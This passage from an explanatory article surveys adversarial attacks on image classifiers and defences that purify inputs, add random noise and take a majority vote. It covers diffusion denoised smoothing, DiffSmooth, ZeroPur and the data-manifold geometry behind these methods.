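# Input purification with random noise and majority voting as a defence against adversarial attacks

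## Adversarial attacks and the idea of cleaning the input

Input purification with random noise and majority voting defends classifiers, the machine-learning models that assign labels to inputs such as photographs, against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, somebody alters an input slightly so that the classifier labels it wrongly. The defence leaves the classifier unchanged. It filters the input to move it back towards ordinary data and adds random noise to many copies, either before or after filtering. The classifier then labels each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. The order of filtering and adding noise affects what can be proved about the defence, and its performance in experiments depends heavily on how much the attacker knows.

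### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label they had chosen. The changes were barely visible to people, but AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich.

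The usual textbook example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a photograph of a panda was altered to fool GoogLeNet, a network that sorts pictures into ImageNet categories. In the paper's figure, reprinted in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, GoogLeNet labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

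Finding such a change takes one calculation. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost that training tried to lower, for a network with parameters θ, an image x and its correct label y. The attacker computes how J responds to each pixel value and then moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method, and they use a linear model to explain why it is so effective. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε shifts the output by εmn. A change of ε is too small to notice, but even a small image has thousands of inputs, and the changes all shift the output in the same direction.

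Random noise has no such alignment, so its effects largely cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, but the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise can be used as a defence because it does so much less harm than deliberate changes, provided the classifier can still classify the noisy copies correctly.

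### Budgets and norms

Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm. If δ lists the changes to all n pixel values, the two common norms are

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the maximum at once. An L2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can change one value a lot or many values a little. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single pixel value move by half the brightness scale if no other value changes.

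Sizes of changes measured in the L-infinity and L2 norms can't be compared directly. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker make an L2 change of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A guarantee for L2 changes up to 0.5 doesn't cover most of the changes this budget allows.

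The customary budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), which takes both values from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models. Attacks can succeed with a much smaller budget. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a budget of 1/255 reduces the accuracy of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it against written descriptions, from 83.9% to 0.7% on a set of food photographs.

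### What the attacker knows

The weakest relevant attacker sees only the classifier's answers, but can still fool it because adversarial examples can transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of the examples made for one network also fool networks trained separately, even on different data. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) simulated an attacker who starts with 150 images, has the target label synthetic variations of them, trains a substitute network on the answers and attacks the substitute. The resulting images cut the target's accuracy by up to 70%.

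Another attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that a defence is applied before the classifier. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls this setting "oblivious". The most demanding case is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the whole defence, including the purifier and the noise, and designs the attack around it.

The term "white-box" does not clearly distinguish the last two cases. In *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a white-box attacker has access to the classifier's weights. For Samangouei and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the defence, and they add a stronger attacker who also has the random seed. "White-box accuracy" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017)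 also describes a "grey-box" attacker, who has the classifier's parameters and is aware of the defence but lacks the defence's parameters.

Fenaux and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge, because companies guard their parameters and limits on the number of queries weaken attacks that rely on the model's answers. But their experiment, with nine attacks and 181 models, shows that an attacker needs little information. Attackers who prepared on a defended model did better against defended targets, and earlier tests that used only undefended stand-ins understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Secrecy offers even less protection when anyone can download the defence's purifier.

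### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. A purifier can lower it by removing detail the classifier needs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a particular attack at a stated budget. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) measures both by running images through the purifier and classifier together. It reports 0% robust accuracy for the classifier alone under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

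A robust accuracy figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because a better attack may succeed on images where the one tested failed. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce this problem in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* by running many attacks on each image and keeping the most damaging result. The bound can be loose. For example, PixelDefend, a purifier described below, had a published robust accuracy of 46% with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but the attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced this to 9% at the same budget.

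For a given input, a proof may establish a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only within the stated norm and distance. In the voting defence, the proof also has a small stated probability of error because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical because they require too much computation.

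### Retraining the classifier, or cleaning the input

The most established defence is adversarial training: generate attacks while the classifier is learning, and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first cheap version, which minimises an average of two costs,

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

with α = 0.5, so that clean and attacked images count equally. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits fell a little as well, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first trial. As a control they trained with random noise of the same size in place of attacks, and the error on attacked digits stayed at 86% to 90%. Noise during training, with no vote afterwards, bought almost nothing.

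The gain on clean digits did not carry over to harder tasks. Fenaux and colleagues list average clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 94.02% for 12 undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones, though the architectures differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. Adversarial training also tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. Schott and colleagues examined the best adversarially trained digit classifier of 2018, which kept 88.79% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.3. Measured in L2, however, the changes needed to fool it were as small as for an undefended network. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because each training step includes an attack. *TARO* (2026) lists all three drawbacks.

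Someone who has downloaded a large model, or who lacks its training data, may be unable to use adversarial training. A defence that acts only when an input arrives requires much less up front, though it adds work to every prediction. Song and colleagues offered theirs for "already deployed models", and *DBLP* (2025) describes purification as "plug-and-play". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* that one purifier can also protect several classifiers, whereas adversarial training must be repeated for each.

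In Fu and Zhang's comparison on CLIP, an adversarially fine-tuned version called TeCoA reaches 13.9% robust and 30.0% clean accuracy on the food photographs. COLA, which corrects the model's internal representation of the picture without changing any weights, reaches 63.8% and 84.5%. The test attack was a ten-step one at 1/255, and Fu and Zhang don't state whether it took the defences into account. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) acknowledges that existing defences of this type "remain susceptible" to attacks built to get around them, so COLA may well not keep its lead against an attacker who knows about it.

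### What "training-free" covers

Authors use "training-free" for methods that require quite different amounts of work. In the most common one, the defender freezes the classifier and purifies inputs with an existing generative model, trained for another purpose and used unchanged. TARO does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) classes diffusion purifiers as methods that need no training, but this is true only in the sense that they need no further training. The generative model was trained on a large set of images, and a defender whose data look nothing like them can't rely on it.

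Other defences leave the classifier unchanged but train a new purifier. Defense-GAN trains its generator on the classifier's training images. DBLP is plug-and-play in that it doesn't alter the classifier, but it still has to distil a new purifier. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) goes further and fine-tunes the purifier using true labels. When that tuning uses generated attacks, the defence depends on which attacks were chosen for training, an objection TARO raises against purifiers of this type. Avoiding that dependence was one of the reasons for moving away from adversarial training.

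In its strictest sense, the term means that no generative model is used. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the classifier and a blur filter, and requires no training. It compares the classifier's internal representation of the image with that of a blurred copy and adjusts the image to bring the two closer. It repeats this several times, then moves the image further in the resulting direction. This requires gradients from inside the classifier, so someone who can only query the classifier cannot use the method. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which also carries the label, determines whether to correct each input and how strongly.

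The loosest reading, and the natural one for the noise-and-vote defence, requires only that the classifier not be trained further. The purifier may still be a previously trained model.

### The first purifiers, and the vote

All the early purifiers assume that natural images lie on a data manifold, a lower-dimensional set within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that an attack pushes an image off it. Purification then means projecting the image back onto the manifold by moving it to the nearest point, though real purifiers only approximate this.

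*MagNet* (2017) cleans inputs with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes its two stages. A detector rejects an input if its reconstruction differs too much from the original or changes the classifier's output too much. A "reformer" then rebuilds the remaining inputs and passes them to the classifier. The autoencoders learn only from normal images, by minimising the average squared difference between image and reconstruction.

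PixelDefend followed in the same year, using an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel value from those before it. It replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. That distance must be large enough to remove the attack but small enough to avoid changing what the image shows. Song and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried.

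Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For an incoming image x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂², using gradient descent from several random starting points. It then classifies G(z) instead of x. G(z) leaves out anything in x that G can't produce, ideally including the attack. Samangouei and colleagues expected the search loop to make gradient-based attacks difficult.

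By late 2018, Schott and colleagues counted all three among the defences that had not proved effective. They explained that many adversarial examples still look like normal data, and that the classifier behind the projection is as fragile as before.

Majority voting developed separately from input cleaning. Schott and colleagues list projection onto a manifold and randomisation as different families of defence. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (2019) describes randomised defences as transforming the input at random many times and taking the majority label, which improves accuracy on attacked images but reduces it on clean ones. Randomized smoothing, the version that uses Gaussian noise, has the advantage that its vote supports a proof of robustness.

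*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) combined purification with randomized smoothing. Its purifier withstood most attacks but failed against a strong one that estimated gradients through the whole purification process. To counter this attack, the method added Gaussian noise to the image before purifying it, enough to mask the attacker's much smaller change. Adding noise first also let the system take a vote over many noisy copies and claim a robustness certificate from randomized smoothing.

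## How the defence works, step by step

### The algorithm

The noise-first order has the clearest published recipe. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, write it in under 15 lines of pseudocode and take the voting part from the standard procedure for randomized smoothing. Before any image arrives, the defender picks a purifier, a noise level σ, a number of copies n, and a threshold η that controls when the defence declines to answer. The defence then handles an image x as follows:

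1. Set the purifier's strength to match σ. For a diffusion model this means choosing a timestep, as explained below.
2. Make n copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
3. Run each noisy copy through the purifier.
4. Classify each purified copy and count one vote for its label.
5. Take the two labels with the most votes, and call their totals n_A and n_B.
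6. Return the leading label if a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give such an uneven split with probability η or less. Otherwise abstain.

Experiments usually set σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A larger σ makes the vote more robust but lowers its accuracy on clean images. About ten noisy copies are enough for a quick answer, but a certificate requires many more because the defender must estimate how often the classifier would return the leading label. Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

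*Denoised smoothing*, a Microsoft blog post by Salman, illustrates the procedure with a photograph of an elephant and six noisy copies. Without a purifier, an ordinary classifier labels four copies "cup" and two "elephant", so the majority vote is wrong. The classifier was not trained on heavy noise, so the noise added as a defence makes it mislabel most of the copies. With a purifier in front of it, the same classifier labels four copies "elephant" and two "cup", and the vote gives the correct label.

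The blog post's version has no option to abstain. Under step 6, a vote of four to two would lead to abstention, because six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 69% of the time. A vote of six to none would pass a threshold of 5%, because the chance of a unanimous result is about 3%. With 100 copies, roughly the same ratio as four to two, 67 to 33, would pass even a threshold of 0.1%.

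### What each step removes

In the noise-first order, the purifier's main job is to remove the Gaussian noise that the defence itself added. This is much easier than removing the attack, because the defender knows exactly how the noise behaves and can make unlimited training examples. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) write in *Denoised Smoothing* that they don't intend their denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation, which may lie in directions that are hard to find. The added noise is meant to mask the attack, and the vote corrects the remaining mistakes as long as the correct label still comes up most often.

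In *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, the noise masks the attack because it is much larger. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, while an attack at the usual budget has a length of at most 1.74.

This comparison overstates the effect of the noise, though, because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions while the attack pushes in one. In that direction, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.25, so a full-strength attack shifts all the noisy copies by seven times as much. The vote is correct only if the purifier and classifier together get most of these shifted copies right.

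### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model learns to undo noise of many different strengths. Its forward process mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t sets the strength of the noise. At t = 0, ᾱ_t is 1 and the image is clean. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls towards 0 and the noise takes over. In training, the model receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. Given a prediction ε_θ(x_t, t), the defender can rearrange the formula to estimate the clean image in a single calculation:

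x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is one-shot denoising. Image generators use a longer reverse process. At each step, the model estimates the clean image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image to get a slightly less noisy one, and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this until t = 0.

DiffPure, an influential diffusion purifier, adds noise to the incoming image with the forward process and then removes the noise with the reverse process, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. DiffPure has no majority vote, so it amounts to the noise-first order with a single copy.

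In one test, most of DiffPure's protection came from the denoising rather than from the attacker's inability to predict the noise. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) used the same noise pattern every time and reported 67% robust accuracy, compared with 88% for the original random version. Rotating through three fixed patterns was enough to match the original.

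### Matching the noise to a timestep

The vote uses copies of the form x + δ, where δ is noise with standard deviation σ. The diffusion model expects the image to have been scaled down as well. Multiplying the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t scales the image correctly and leaves noise with standard deviation √ᾱ_t · σ, whereas the model expects √(1 − ᾱ_t). Setting the two equal gives the rule for choosing the timestep:

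σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t, which is the same as ᾱ_t = 1 / (1 + σ²)

The right-hand side of the first equation grows steadily with t, so a simple search finds the timestep. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts up from zero and stops at the first timestep where the right-hand side reaches σ².

The value of ᾱ_t depends on the pixel scale. Suppose the defender wants σ = 0.25 with pixel values between 0 and 1. The diffusion models in these experiments take inputs between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the same noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on their scale. The rule then gives ᾱ_t = 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The defender converts the noisy copy to the new scale and multiplies it by √0.8, about 0.894. The noise in the model's input then has a standard deviation of √0.2, about 0.447.

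The timestep depends on how quickly the model's noise schedule lowers ᾱ_t. In a simplified version of one published schedule, ᾱ_t = cos²(πt/2T). With T = 1,000 steps, ᾱ_t reaches 0.8 at about step 295. A defender who forgot to change the scale would get ᾱ_t = 0.94 and choose step 156. The model would then be set for about half the noise actually present, and would probably leave some of it in the picture. Distances also need converting, so Carlini and colleagues halve their certified radii to express them on the scale from 0 to 1.

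### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that, in this defence, ordinary classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step than in many, although many small steps work better for generating pictures from pure noise. They argue that the first estimate already uses all the information the noisy image contains about the original, and that each later step can only lose information because it adds fresh noise.

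In their examples at σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising produces blurry pictures that mostly remain faithful to the original, while the full reverse process produces sharp, realistic pictures with invented details. Some of these sharper pictures show a different kind of object, so the classification error in effect occurs during purification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also describes errors building up over the steps and notes that the long process is slow.

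The fresh noise added during sampling seems to harm accuracy more than the number of steps does. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which takes 18 steps and adds no noise between them. At σ = 0.5, it raised a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%. A larger classifier with more pretraining gained much less, from 71.6% to 73.1%. The sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for each copy, which is hard to do when a certificate requires 100,000 copies.

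### Noise first: denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues were the first to add noise before denoising for classifiers not trained to handle noise. They place a denoiser D in front of a fixed classifier f and treat the pair as a single base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f(D(x + δ)) gives most often over random draws of the noise δ. Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, so its certificate applies to the pair without any change to f.

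The denoisers are ordinary image-restoration networks, and each noise level needs its own. Salman and colleagues compare two training objectives. One minimises the average squared difference between the restored and original images:

L_MSE = E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

The other, called the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier's output on the restored image disagrees with the label that the same classifier gives the clean image, so it needs no true labels. A denoiser with low squared error can still blur the few details that the classifier relies on. On CIFAR-10, the stability objective gave better certificates than the squared-error objective when the defender had full access to the classifier.

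Training with the stability objective requires gradients from the classifier, which users of a commercial labelling service can't get. Salman and colleagues therefore trained denoisers on substitute classifiers (14 for CIFAR-10) and found that the denoisers also worked with classifiers they hadn't been trained with. They applied the method to services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai using only the answers those services return.

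Carlini and colleagues' version, diffusion denoised smoothing, replaces the specially trained denoiser with a published diffusion model that removes the noise in a single step. The same model handles every noise level, since the defender only has to change the timestep. For CIFAR-10 they combined a diffusion model of 50 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. For ImageNet the diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. They credit Lee (2021) with the first attempt at this combination, and suspect that the diffusion models of the time weren't good enough.

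A diffusion model used in one shot removes noise better than a denoiser built for the purpose. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, classification accuracy was 60.1% with the model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with the model trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels evidently helps the model learn something about images that it can use at this one.

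### Purify first

In the purify-first order, the defender purifies x to get x̂, adds noise to n copies of x̂, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. The purifier runs once instead of n times, which makes the defence much faster because purification is usually the slowest step.

However, the classifier now receives noisy images. An ordinary classifier will make the same mistakes as in the elephant example, so the defender must use very little noise or a classifier trained to tolerate it. The purifier's task is also harder, because there is no noise to mask the attack and a model trained to remove Gaussian noise has not been trained to remove deliberate perturbations.

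The order also changes what a certificate covers. When purification comes first, the vote guarantees that small changes to the purified input x̂ won't alter the answer, but the attacker changes x. If a small change to x can make the purifier produce a very different x̂, the guarantee may not cover that change. In the noise-first order, the purifier is part of the base classifier, so the certificate applies to x itself.

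### Purifying the same image repeatedly

A random purifier gives a different result each time, so the defender can run it repeatedly on one image and combine the answers. The method in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, called Adaptive Denoising Purification, has all its randomness at the start. It adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and then improves the image in steps that involve no further noise:

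x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k · s(x_k)

Here s is a score network, trained on noisy images to point toward the clean original. To adapt the step size α_k to the image, the method takes a tiny trial step, measures how quickly the score changes, and picks a step size that should shrink the score by about 5%. It stops when the score is close to zero. The method runs the whole procedure ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's confidences over the results. Earlier purifiers of this family typically needed more than 1,000 steps per run, while this one needs only a few.

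*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) relies on the randomness of the reverse process itself. It runs the many-step process several times on the same input with different random seeds, classifies each result and takes a majority vote. The fresh noise that lowered accuracy in a single run is useful here because it makes the runs produce different images.

Their analysis, for an ideal diffusion model, gives the probability that a run on an attacked image x_a ends at a particular image x:

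probability of x ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / 2σ_t²)

The factor p(x) is high for images that are common in the data, and the other factor is high for images close to x_a. A run is therefore likely to end at a plausible image near the input. If an attacked image of an elephant becomes an image of a slightly different elephant, the label is still correct, so the run doesn't have to recover the original photograph. The vote estimates which label is most common among these plausible images.

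To obtain a certificate, Xiao and colleagues apply randomized smoothing on top of this procedure. There are then two rounds of voting, first among the purified versions of each noisy copy and then among the copies. This multiplies the number of purifications, each of which already takes many steps.

### DiffSmooth: noise before and after

Zhang and colleagues designed DiffSmooth to get a similar benefit with less computation. It purifies each noisy copy only once and repeats the classification instead, because a classifier takes much less computation to run than a diffusion model.

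DiffSmooth begins like diffusion denoised smoothing, by adding noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and purifying each in one shot. It then makes m versions of each purified copy and adds less noise, with standard deviation σ′, to each version. The classifier scores all m versions, and DiffSmooth averages the confidences. The label with the highest average becomes that copy's vote. The main experiments use m = 21, though five versions give useful certificates.

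On its own, the inner stage follows the purify-first order. It purifies the image, adds noise and combines the resulting answers. The outer stage adds noise before purification. It treats the purifier and everything after it as the base classifier, so the outer vote still certifies the original input.

The defence adds noise to the purified image only because Zhang and colleagues use classifiers trained on noisy images, which work best on inputs with a similar amount of noise. The best σ′ is close to σ for classifiers trained only with noise, but about half of σ works better for classifiers that also had adversarial training. Purification leaves images a little blurry, and Zhang and colleagues found that using slightly more inner noise than the nominal amount (0.03 extra on CIFAR-10) compensates for this.

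In tests without the purifier, small amounts of inner noise made little difference on CIFAR-10, but certified accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply because the inner noise was added on top of the outer noise. The inner stage helps only after the purifier has removed the outer noise.

### A purifier without a generative model

ZeroPur, the blur-based method by Liu and colleagues, works in two stages. The first, Guided Shift, starts from the incoming image plus a little random noise. At each step it blurs the current image and compares the classifier's internal representations of the two versions, z and z̃, by their cosine similarity:

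d(z, z̃) = z · z̃ / (‖z‖ ‖z̃‖)

It then moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises this similarity. The calculation resembles the fast gradient sign method, except that it increases the similarity between two representations instead of the classifier's loss. After ten steps the image has usually moved in a helpful direction, but it has also become blurrier, and the classifier performs poorly on blurred images.

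The second stage, Adaptive Projection, therefore keeps the direction and drops the blurred target. It goes back to the incoming image x and compares it with the shifted image x_g at several layers of the classifier. Over 50 steps it looks for an image x_p that goes as far as possible in the same direction, by maximising this product at each layer l:

(f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)) · (f_l(x_g) − f_l(x))

Here f_l is the classifier's output at layer l. ZeroPur cannot detect whether an image has been attacked, so clean images could change too much. A penalty on the perceptual difference between x_p and x limits this.

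Both stages also limit how far any pixel value may move. Liu and colleagues set that limit to 1.25 times the attacker's budget, which a real defender would have to guess. On CIFAR-10, lowering the limit to half the attacker's budget reduced robust accuracy from 69.62% to 34.71%, while setting it too high reduced accuracy much less.

ZeroPur gives one answer for each image, with no vote and no certificate. In principle, it could purify images either before or after noise is added. If the noise were added first, ZeroPur would have to use the classifier's representation of a very noisy image to guide purification, and ordinary classifiers are least reliable on such images. It would also need 60 rounds of gradient calculations for every noisy copy. Purifying first would require only one purification per image, but the classifier would then have to classify images with added noise.

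### Counting votes or averaging confidences

A hard vote gives every copy the same weight. Averaging gives more weight to copies on which the classifier is confident. If F_c(x̂_i) is the confidence that the classifier assigns to label c on purified copy i, the averaged answer is the label with the largest value of

(1/n) · Σ F_c(x̂_i)

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the classifier gives "elephant" 51% on two copies and 5% on a third, with the rest going to "cup". The hard vote is two to one for "elephant", but averaging the confidences gives "cup", at about 64%.

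Averaging makes better use of a small number of copies when the confidences are informative, because a hard vote treats 51% and 99% alike. But confident mistakes, like the panda labelled "gibbon", affect an average more than a hard vote, where each copy counts for only one vote. Hard voting also works with services that return only a label.

The usual certificate uses vote counts. This works because each copy either gets the leading label or doesn't, so the defender can estimate the probability of that label from the count. DiffSmooth can average confidences in its inner stage and still use this certificate, since each outer copy contributes exactly one label.

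### Which designs need no training

| Design | Where noise enters | How the answers combine | What the defender trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues | Before purification | Hard vote | A denoiser for each noise level |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | Before purification | Hard vote | Nothing |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification, *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* | Before purification | Averaged confidences | A score network |
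| DensePure, Xiao and colleagues | During purification, and before it for certificates | Hard vote | Nothing |
| DiffSmooth, Zhang and colleagues | Before and after purification | Averages inside, hard vote outside | A noise-tolerant classifier, unless one is available |
| ZeroPur, Liu and colleagues | Only a small random start | Single answer | Nothing |

"Nothing" in the last column means nothing beyond a suitable diffusion model that the defender can download, except for ZeroPur, which doesn't use one. ZeroPur still has to be tuned. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights of its two competing terms separately for each dataset and classifier pair, and the best values differ by up to a factor of 100.

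Some of the strongest published results also come from versions that involve extra training, so someone with only an ordinary classifier can't expect to match them. Carlini and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 certificates after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. ZeroPur's highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with a classifier trained on heavily altered pictures, which made it more tolerant of blur. For DiffSmooth's best ImageNet results, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a large classifier on noisy images for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data.

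## Theory and measurements of where adversarial examples lie

The defence assumes that attacks push images off the data manifold, so that moving an image back undoes the attack. It also assumes that random noise rarely does as much harm as a perturbation chosen by an attacker. Experiments support both assumptions, but neither is enough to make the defence work. An attacker can search for adversarial examples along the manifold, and noise that does little harm to a clean image may also do little to repair an attacked one.

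### Why most directions lead off the manifold

The dimension of a data manifold is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still look like ordinary data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the codimension, which is the number of pixel values d minus the manifold's dimension k. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites an estimate of about 30 for the dimension of CIFAR-100. Images in CIFAR-100, like those in CIFAR-10, have 3,072 values each, so the codimension is roughly 3,040, and almost every direction in which an attacker could move an image leads off the manifold.

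Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the attacker start from any point on the manifold and move it by up to ε. To resist every such attack, a classifier must correctly label every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube extends in all d dimensions, but the training images lie only on the manifold, so a classifier can label every point on the manifold correctly and still mislabel points just beside it.

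Adversarial training adds some coverage, but only within a distance ε of each training image. If the tube is thin enough not to overlap itself, the balls of radius ε around N training images fill at most roughly this share of its volume, up to a constant factor:

(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · N / V

Here V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. The share falls towards zero as the codimension grows. Even if the manifold is flat and the training images form a regular grid so dense that the balls cover all of it, the balls fill less than 10⁻²⁶ of the tube when k = 30 and d = 3,072, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula for this case.

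The same geometry supports projecting inputs onto the manifold. If a purifier can move any point in the tube to the nearest point of the manifold, the classifier only has to be right on the manifold. An exact projection returns a point of the original class whenever ε is less than half the distance between the two closest classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar guarantee for a classifier that in effect projects onto its training set by copying the label of the nearest training image, provided the training images are dense enough.

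### Tests on data with a known manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so the clearest tests use artificial images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. The program that draws the letters defines the manifold exactly. They attacked 1,000 test images with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and then searched for the closest image to each that the program could draw.

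The closest drawing was nearly always the original image, so the distance from the attacked image to the manifold was about the same as the length of the attack. The attack had therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. EMNIST's exact manifold is unknown, so they approximated it by a flat surface through the original image and 50 neighbouring images.

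One proposed explanation for why adversarial perturbations leave the image manifold at a right angle is based on how classifiers learn. Training lowers the cost J almost to zero on ordinary images. If J stays constant along the manifold, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, and so is an attack that follows the gradient. This argument holds only if the classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary images, because J isn't constant where the classifier gets them wrong.

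The FONTS test overstates how well a purifier would do. While searching for the closest drawing, Stutz and colleagues kept the letter and typeface fixed at their true values and adjusted only position, shear, scale and rotation, so the search could not have turned an A into a B. A real purifier doesn't know the class and can make that mistake. The experiment is good evidence about the direction of attacks, but weaker evidence about how often purification restores the right label.

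Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared attacks on and off a known manifold more directly. They generated pictures of curves and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. The network classified 98.75% of test images correctly. Adversarial pixel changes within an L2 budget of 0.15, which are very hard to spot, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

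They then attacked the numbers from which the program draws each curve, so that every result was still a valid drawing, and had the program recompute the correct label. The most damaging of nine attack sizes left accuracy at 94.8%. The size limits on the two attacks are not directly comparable, because one applies to changes in pixel values and the other to changes in drawing parameters. But the nine sizes ranged from about 0.02 to 4.8, so the on-manifold attack probably did not fail only because it was too small.

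The remaining errors mostly involved curves close to the true dividing line, where people also find the crossing hard to see. The number of errors also depends on the amount of training data. With about 33,000 training images, the same network reached only 89.35% accuracy on unattacked curves. These mistakes are errors on the manifold, so projection cannot correct them.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

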